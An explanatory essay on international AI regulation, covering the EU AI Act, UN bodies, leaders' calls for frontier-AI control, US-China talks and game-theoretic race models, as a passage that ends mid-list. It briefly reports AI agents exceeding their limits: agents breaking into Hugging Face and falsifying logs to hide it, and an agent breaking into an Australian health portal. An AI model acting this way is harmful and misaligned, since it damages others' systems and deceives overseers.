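# Harmonised International AI Regulation: The Case for Global Coordination and the Objection That It Concentrates Authority

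## What harmonised AI regulation means and what exists at the end of 2026

Harmonised AI regulation means that several countries regulate artificial intelligence under shared rules. The rules may be identical, or they may set a minimum that each country is free to exceed. Governments have long harmonised rules for aircraft and medicines, but they have only recently begun to do so for AI. The European Union has had a common AI law for its 27 member states since 2024. At the global level, governments have so far produced mostly declarations, forums and expert panels.

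Supporters of common rules argue that no country can protect itself alone, because a dangerous AI system built in one country can do harm in every other. Opponents answer that common rules would give a few officials, companies or states authority over a very powerful technology. How far either argument applies to a proposal depends on what the countries would share, and people use "harmonisation" for quite different arrangements.

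### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and centralisation

Suppose a company wants to sell its pacemaker in two countries. One country's regulator requires the battery to last through eight years of simulated use, while the other requires ten.

If the countries *harmonise*, they agree on one requirement, say ten years. The company may still have to file two applications, and the two regulators may still judge the same test results differently, but they apply the same rule. Under *mutual recognition*, each country keeps its own requirement and accepts the other's approvals, so a pacemaker that passed the eight-year test can be sold in the country that demands ten years of its own manufacturers. Under *centralisation*, a joint agency writes the requirement, examines the file and issues a single licence for both countries, which it can also withdraw.

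A country gives up something different in each case. With harmonised rules, it can no longer lower the requirement at will, but its own officials still decide on each product. Mutual recognition lets it keep its own rules but takes away some of its control over what enters the market, and it gives companies a reason to apply wherever approval is easiest, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. A central agency removes that incentive, but it also removes the check of a second regulator deciding independently. If the agency approves a faulty pacemaker, or refuses a good one because a competitor lobbied the agency, the mistake applies in both countries.

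Real systems combine these approaches. Countries can harmonise their rules and then recognise each other's approvals, which is easier once the rules match. They can also centralise approval of a few especially dangerous products and leave the rest to national regulators.

### Writing, checking and enforcing

Regulatory authority can be split into three powers: writing rules, checking whether companies or governments comply, and enforcing the rules. Checking involves testing products, reading documents or inspecting sites. Enforcement means fining a company, ordering it to withdraw a product or, between states, imposing a sanction.

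A national government or an international body can hold each of the three powers, so there are eight possible arrangements. Most proposals for AI divide the powers between the two levels. A treaty could set the safety tests that every advanced model must pass, while national institutes run the tests and national courts impose the fines. Or international inspectors could visit data centres and report what they find, leaving all punishment to governments. Their reports could embarrass a government and alert its neighbours, but the inspectors could not close a company. The fear of an overbearing global regulator applies most directly to a body that holds all three powers.

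The powers overlap somewhat. If a rule requires only that a model be "acceptably safe", whoever checks compliance decides what that means in practice, and so in effect writes part of the rule. A small technical power, such as the right to change a numerical limit without new legislation, can matter as much as a seat at the original negotiation.

### Frontier AI, existential risk and compute thresholds

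*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those about to surpass them. Because these systems keep changing, a law that listed particular models would soon be out of date. Unlike a program that does one job, such as reading X-rays, a general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or, when a developer connects it to the right tools, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The industry calls a system that works by itself in this way an agent. The behaviour of agents drew much of the political interest in late 2026. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

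An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a month could kill many people, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors would rebuild. With AI, the usual scenarios are loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off systems that act against their interests, and deliberate misuse, such as designing a pathogen. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also fit the definition, so both critics and supporters of global regulation can appeal to existential risk. The probability of these outcomes is disputed. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at the Bridgetown summit in November, pointed to warnings of existential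 threats from the technology's own developers. That is a reason to investigate, though it gives no estimate of the risk.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training a model, above which rules apply. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For the common type of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

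training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction, plus four to work out how to improve that prediction. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while one with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers only the larger model.

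Regulators like to measure training computation because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it from the chips involved. But it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from less computation, and the measure leaves out the computation a model uses after training to work through a problem. The alternative is a capability threshold, which depends on what a system can do. That is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to build the model and test it properly before anyone knows whether it meets the threshold.

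### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments passing their own versions. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment). It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI.

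Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers can contest this presumption, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate models below the threshold. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also have to reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

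The legislators divided the three powers differently for the two kinds of product:

| Power | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | European Parliament and the governments of the member states, on a proposal from the Commission | The same; the Commission can also adjust the compute threshold, unless Parliament or the governments object |
| Checking compliance | The provider itself or an accredited testing body, then national authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
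| Enforcing | National authorities | The Commission |

Member states thus harmonised the rules for most AI and centralised supervision of the most general models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it can also fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

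The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It did not change the date for the powers over general-purpose models. As this delay shows, harmonisation keeps any one country from falling behind the common rule, but it also lets one decision in Brussels delay the rule for all 27 countries, an effect its supporters mention less often.

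The Act binds companies anywhere that put their models on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. It does not cover military or national-security uses. Its use as a model for the world is limited because the EU already had a parliament, a court whose judgments member states accept and a legal way for a country to leave, and a global regulator would have to start without most of these.

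### What exists beyond the European Union

Among the international instruments, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is closest in legal form to the EU's law, because it is a treaty and can be legally binding. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. Signing does not bring the convention's duties into effect. It enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it then binds only the states that have ratified. The count of ratifications in the Council's treaty register therefore matters more than the longer list of signatures.

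The convention's obligations are loose even for states that ratify it. A state must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and states may exempt activities that protect national security. It sets no compute threshold and no test that frontier models must pass. Governments wrote the principles together, but each supervises compliance at home and reports to a joint conference, which has no power to impose fines.

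The United Nations has two bodies that concern AI in general, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Assembly asked them for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that the report covered harms to children, the erosion of democratic institutions and the need for guardrails. In September the panel added a brief on safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Neither body can bind a state, so any influence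 they have will come from agreement on the facts, which a later treaty would also need.

On 21 September 2026 Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre went a step further and launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The original text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names: leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, with two signatures from Finland, and the President of the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa are on the list. The leaders make three requests:

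1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

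Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. The Call is worded more cautiously. The institution would help write rules and "enable" checking, which need not mean that its own staff do it, and its only stated response to a dangerous system is to call governments together. Some press accounts described powers that the signatories did not ask for. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, for example, the institution sets binding standards and carries out the inspections itself.

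The Call does not bind its signatories either. It creates no agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China and Britain were absent from the first list of signatories. By November, support had grown to 32 states and the European Commission, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as reported in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. But the number of signatures is a weak measure of support when the two countries with the leading developers have not signed.

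Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole approach is misdirected. According to cash.ch, he told reporters that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the US government could already hold developers to account under existing European law and laws against computer intrusion. He has a point about timing, since the Commission can fine a developer now. But his remedy depends on authorities that are willing to use their powers, and it offers little to a country that has neither a large market nor a developer on its territory.

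Countries in that position were the main concern of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted in Barbados on 23 November. Mottley wanted buyers to have the right to switch off the AI they had bought, and she said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, which reports both demands, calls the closing declaration a political appeal and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Participants also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

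Guterres used the summit to ask governments for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year. The organisers described something more modest than a global regulator. Gill said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and Guterres told the summit that he did not assume one model for everyone. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) summarises his proposal as comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. Countries would keep all three powers but describe their results in the same terms. That could help lead to mutual recognition, since a government can hardly accept another's safety test if it cannot tell what was tested.

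French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his separate Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. In a video message, he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported the call. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports his proposal but gives no details of how it would work. If large markets did adopt such a condition, they could enforce a voluntary text without an international agency.

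The United States rejects global governance of AI and China promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization, but the two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel is meant to keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a power grid in the other, for example, the victim might think it was an attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation.

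Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the agreed channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports with each other. Even a channel between two governments therefore depends on some harmonisation, at least of what counts as an incident.

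The November meetings produced more talk of restraint than written agreement. Before them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Bessent afterwards said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump announced on 20 November, back in Washington, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not specify their content, a timetable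 or how they would be applied.

None of these statements creates a published duty that either government could accuse the other of breaking. The two sides scheduled the next formal session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. That announcement came before the session, so it doesn't show whether the governments met or agreed on anything.

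## The case for coordination: why national rules may not be enough

Supporters of common rules want much more than governments had agreed to by the end of 2026. They make three arguments, which people often treat as one: harm from AI crosses borders, developers can move to countries with lax rules, and competition makes each state accept more risk than it would without rivals. The kind of agreement a government needs depends on which of these arguments it accepts. A promise to report accidents, for example, does little to reduce competition between states.

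### Harm that crosses borders

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal with figures on the public health insurance scheme, by making its server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

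The damage was small. The portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained above all about the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff found the email the following afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

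Australian law could have been of only limited use here. A rule requiring models to pass a safety test before they go on sale in Australia would probably not have covered an agent that OpenAI was using internally. Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch and the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo both wanted policymakers to look first to existing laws against computer intrusion. But prosecutors can act only on an intrusion that someone has detected, and the government's own systems had not detected this one.

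A duty to warn the victim promptly would have helped more. OpenAI supports one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued that developers should have to give prompt written notice when their models get around another organisation's security and reach its protected systems. He published this on 9 September, the same day, in American time, that OpenAI emailed Canberra. The United States is best placed to impose such a duty on American developers, but it has less reason than Australia to care whether Australians are warned.

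Suppose a safety test costs 10 million dollars and prevents expected damage of 4 million at home and 20 million abroad. The test is worth its price to the world, but a regulator who counts only domestic damage will not require it. Economists call the damage abroad an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that strict rules may not protect even the country that adopts them, because its people can use foreign AI products and be harmed by foreign accidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

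This reasoning applies only to harms that cross borders. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants hurts people where employers use it, so a country can regulate it without other countries' cooperation. By contrast, a pathogen designed with AI could spread between countries, so one country's rules may not be enough. The Medicare incident falls between these cases. Part of the fault lay in Australia, because the portal had a security hole and nobody read the warning for almost 36 hours. The incident is much stronger evidence for a shared duty to report incidents than for a global regulator.

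### Developers that can move

If a country required developers to test every new model for six months before release, a developer could build its next data centre in a neighbouring country without that rule. The first country would lose the jobs and tax revenue but still face the danger, because the model would still be available there over the internet. A government that expects this may never pass the rule, so regulatory arbitrage can weaken regulation even if no company moves.

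There is better evidence that governments fear driving AI development abroad than that developers actually move. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, partly because they might drive innovation elsewhere. The essay suggests that no major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI either because the threat did not seem immediate or because a ban might push the research abroad. Companies appeal to the same fear. In the same text, Lehane asks Congress for mandatory safety rules and warns against rules that drive innovation overseas.

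A frontier developer can't easily leave a country to escape its rules, because it needs great numbers of chips, a large supply of electricity and specialised staff, and it can't move any of these quickly. Moving also wouldn't free it from the rules of a large market such as the EU, whose AI Act covers foreign developers too. For products, the risk of relocation is therefore a much weaker argument for coordination. But rules tied to market access don't cover models that a developer uses only inside the company, and a small country can't rely on them because a developer loses little by staying out of its market.

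A shared minimum standard would deal with arbitrage directly, but only if it covered every country able to host frontier development. A single outsider with enough chips and electricity would undermine it. Mutual recognition without a shared minimum would make arbitrage worse. Ho and colleagues also give a reason for common rules unrelated to danger: developers may refuse to export AI to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, so harmonisation could help the technology spread.

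### Competition between states

Governments would still compete even if no developer relocated. A state may loosen its rules, or never write any, because it wants its own companies to stay ahead. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he was not going to stifle AI's growth. Three years earlier, Ho and colleagues had observed that opponents of AI regulation were citing national competitiveness, and warned that this pressure might grow as AI improved.

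A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Two states each choose to be cautious or to race. If both are cautious, each gets a benefit of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose an amount L. If both race, each gets 5 and the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. Each state's expected payoff is its benefit minus the probability of disaster times L. For example, when L is 20, a state that races alone can expect 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8.

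| What the states do | Expected value | L = 20 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races | 10 − 0.1L for the racer, 2 − 0.1L for the other | 8 and 0 | 5 and −3 |
| Both race | 5 − 0.15L each | 2 each | −2.5 each |

With L = 20, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other is cautious, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious does little to help, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its word.

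An agreement would need a penalty for racing. Each state gains 2 more from racing than from caution, whatever the other does, so an expected penalty above 2 would remove the incentive to race. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 4. Better inspection allows a smaller penalty, but without any penalty, even perfect inspection would leave the incentive to race unchanged.

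With L = 50, caution becomes the best reply to caution, since it brings 6 and racing brings only 5. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because −2.5 is slightly better than −3. Each state wants to do what the other does, and the danger is that both race out of mistrust. Credible assurance may be enough to prevent that. A state does better with caution if it believes the chance that its rival will be cautious is above one in three. At L = 45, that chance must be above 60 per cent. Inspectors who could report what they saw but not punish anyone might give states that much confidence.

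If the harm from an AI disaster is below 40, an agreement needs enforcement, and between 40 and 60 it needs assurance. Above 60, caution is the best choice even if a rival is racing, and a government that believed the harm was that great would hold back without an agreement. So people who disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be are also disagreeing about what kind of regime the world needs. Somebody who thinks the danger is moderate should want the toughest treaty, if any, while somebody who is sure of catastrophe could accept a weaker one if other governments shared that belief.

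The two governments may estimate L differently. Suppose one puts it at 20 and the other at 50. The first will race in any case, and the second will race too if it knows this. Reassuring the second government does no good, because its suspicion is correct. Either the agreement has to punish racing, or somebody has to persuade the first government that L is higher. A scientific panel that both governments trust might do more to persuade it than an inspectorate would.

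Unlike these two, real states choose repeatedly, so each can respond to a violation later. This makes cooperation easier unless the first violation brings a decisive lead. The stronger state may also expect to gain more from a race than the weaker one. Rivalry between companies also differs from rivalry between states. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told the Security Council that citizens should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped, because the race is "not a law of nature" and the companies chose it. He is at least partly right. Only the race between countries needs an international agreement, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and Congress could slow both with one law.

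### When knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous

In the two-state game a state either races or doesn't, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats caution as a matter of degree. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

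A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution to the model is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

They compare three cases. In one, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. In another, each knows only its own. In the last, everyone knows everyone's. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

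- 0 per cent if no team knows any capability;
- about 33 per cent if each team knows its own;
- about 42 per cent if all capabilities are public.

The reason is that a team with information about capabilities can judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the runner-up. At e = 1, its safety level equals that lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader ahead by 0.3 therefore takes so few precautions that the probability of disaster is 70 per cent, whereas one ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions. Teams without this information can't cut their precautions in response to a close race.

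More teams usually increase the risk too. With five teams instead of two and no information, the risk in the same example rises from 0 to 60 per cent. Less enmity always reduces the risk. When enmity is low and a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety, public knowledge of capabilities can become safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is about 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Having no information is still safest, with a risk of 50 per cent.

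This is a problem for anyone who wants international monitoring, because monitoring produces information. But the information in the model is about each team's capability, and the teams can't make agreements about safety. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a developer had taken the required precautions without publishing how good its models were. That becomes difficult if the rules apply only above a capability threshold, since rivals would learn how far a developer had come just from knowing it was under inspection. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they suggest that teams build trust, merge, or agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium.

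The model is also very simple. It assumes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Rivals can no longer be kept ignorant of each other's progress, because developers advertise their test results with each new release. The practical lesson is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A government should be wary of a monitoring scheme that lets rivals see how close the race is without restraining them.

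### Who asks for coordination, and what they ask for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, set the most definite deadline. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations urged governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories include ten Nobel laureates, an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's head of information security (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

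Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, responded within days, telling a UN meeting that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. A year later, governments were still far from what the call had demanded. The framework that Guterres requested at Bridgetown, about five weeks before the deadline, was not meant to be a treaty. A binding agreement with enforcement in place by 31 December seems very unlikely.

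The two best-known American developers made their own appeals in June 2026, four days apart. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its research it now delegates to AI. The company worries that AI systems might design their own successors, which could make it harder for people to keep control. It concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. It argued that without a global mechanism to make a slowdown credible, less cautious developers could use the pause to catch up, as heise online's *Skynet scenario* explains. The company said it would work with others on the systems a credible pause would require, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

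OpenAI followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). *Built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that coordinates the leading AI efforts and makes it possible for the world to slow frontier development when necessary. It describes the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape". It also lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to do a significant part of the company's research by March 2028. They argue that safety research needs such systems too, but OpenAI was still asking for a way to slow development while working on something that could speed up the whole field.

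Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of Google DeepMind had both said earlier in the year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. A developer in the L = 50 version of the game would say this sincerely, but one in the L = 20 version could also say it and then keep racing after its rivals had stopped. Some also suspect that the companies want rules that favour them, and the timing of Anthropic's appeal added to that suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier.

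Amodei was more specific at the Security Council on 23 September. ChannelNews (2026) gives his three proposals:

1. States should begin with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.
2. They should build evaluation and verification systems that keep up with AI development, so that they can see what frontier models are capable of and check each other's commitments.
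3. They should adopt common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that seriously affect global security.

Together, the proposals address all three arguments. The weapons ban and the notification system deal with harm that crosses borders, common tests would leave less room for arbitrage, and verification is meant to reduce the pressure to race. None of the three proposals includes a penalty. They would suit states that will hold back once they trust each other, but would not be enough if racing benefits states regardless. His wish to give states a view of frontier capabilities is also in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' finding, because a government could learn that its rival is only just ahead.

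In June Amodei had asked for mandatory third-party testing and for government power to block models with unacceptable risks at the national level, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, adds that the tests would apply above a compute threshold and cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. National law would then provide the penalty that Amodei's UN proposals lack, but only if each government is willing to use it against its own leading companies.

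The United States and China responded differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that at the September meeting Kratsios again opposed a global regulator and said governments should build up their own expertise and share best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Fu did not commit China to any specific measure. Kratsios's position would still allow some of what Amodei asked for, since governments can share test methods and incident reports without a central body.

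### Would an agreement among a few countries be enough?

Most countries can't build frontier AI. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so a sceptic may ask why nearly 200 governments should negotiate common rules. If the worry is a race, only those in it have to stop. Two governments can also agree faster than 200, would have fewer data centres to inspect, and wouldn't need a global body with authority over countries that pose no danger.

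This is largely right as an account of the race in 2026. The two-state game has two players because no treaty would slow the race without both the United States and China. A coalition that included only one of them would have the same weakness, since its members would be cautious while their rival was not.

The objection weakens over time, because more developers become able to build a given model. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes $1 billion of computation today would take $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. Lehane likewise expects developers around the world to approach today's frontier, including with open models, which anyone can download and run. Just Security contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are expensive to build and difficult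 to hide, whereas weapons that use AI may be neither.

The number of countries an agreement needs to include therefore depends on which systems are dangerous. If only the most capable models of the day can cause a catastrophe, the relevant countries may remain few, because the frontier keeps moving and staying there remains expensive. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as giving a beginner working instructions for a pathogen, developers in many countries will eventually be able to reach it. An agreement between two states would then delay the danger by a few years. That delay could be valuable, particularly if the two states used it to bring in others before the ability had spread.

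The few countries that lead in AI could try to slow its spread themselves by regulating their own companies wherever they operate and restricting exports of the chips that other countries need. By 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already limiting sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China (Ho et al., 2023). Such measures might prevent some regulatory arbitrage without a worldwide treaty, but they would let a handful of governments decide who may build advanced AI, and the excluded countries would have a strong incentive to evade the restrictions.

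Two governments that negotiate with each other will address the harms they fear from each other, but they have less reason to take precautions that protect other countries. Australia, for example, has no frontier developer and is not part of the incident channel between the United States and China, yet an American AI agent got into its health portal in June 2026.

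## Proposals for common minimum standards enforced by national regulators

A country such as Australia could join an organisation that set a minimum standard for every member's AI regulator. Researchers have published several designs for such arrangements since 2023. In all of them, countries agree on the minimum together and each government applies it to the companies on its own territory. Most of the designs use trade to press countries to join, by making it harder for a country that stays out to sell its AI products or buy the chips it needs to train new models.

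### Four possible institutions

Much of this discussion goes back to Ho and colleagues, who listed the tasks that countries might want to perform jointly and grouped them into four model institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they do.
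- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it, much as the Gavi alliance does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to study how to make AI safer.

They worried that their proposed Collaborative might spread dangerous systems along with useful ones, and that the Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies that build the models. The UN's scientific panel has since taken on much the same task as the proposed commission.

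The later proposals for common standards mostly develop the Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues left open how closely it would monitor its members. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or the organisation could check national regulators or find and inspect large data centres. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it would be to get countries to agree to it. To make membership attractive, they also suggested that members could reserve access to computing resources for each other and refuse AI from countries without a certificate.

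### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed version of this proposal. Under its system of jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would assess countries, while national regulators would oversee companies. For example, the American regulator would decide whether OpenAI may train a certain model, and the IAIO would decide whether that regulator does its job well enough.

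Secrecy is one reason for dividing the work this way. Anyone who examines a frontier model thoroughly may learn how its developer built it, and governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors gain that knowledge. If only the national regulator sees the details, the IAIO can't leak them.

Once countries broadly agreed on the minimum, the IAIO would write the standard with national regulators and companies. Its board would include states with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society. To keep the leading states participating, Trager and colleagues consider copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which guarantees board seats to the ten countries that its outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology.

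As an example of what the standard could contain, they describe three licences that every certified country would have to introduce:

1. A licence for each model whose training takes more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training begins, the developer tells the regulator about the data, the hardware and the training method, and either the developer or an outside evaluator assesses the risks.
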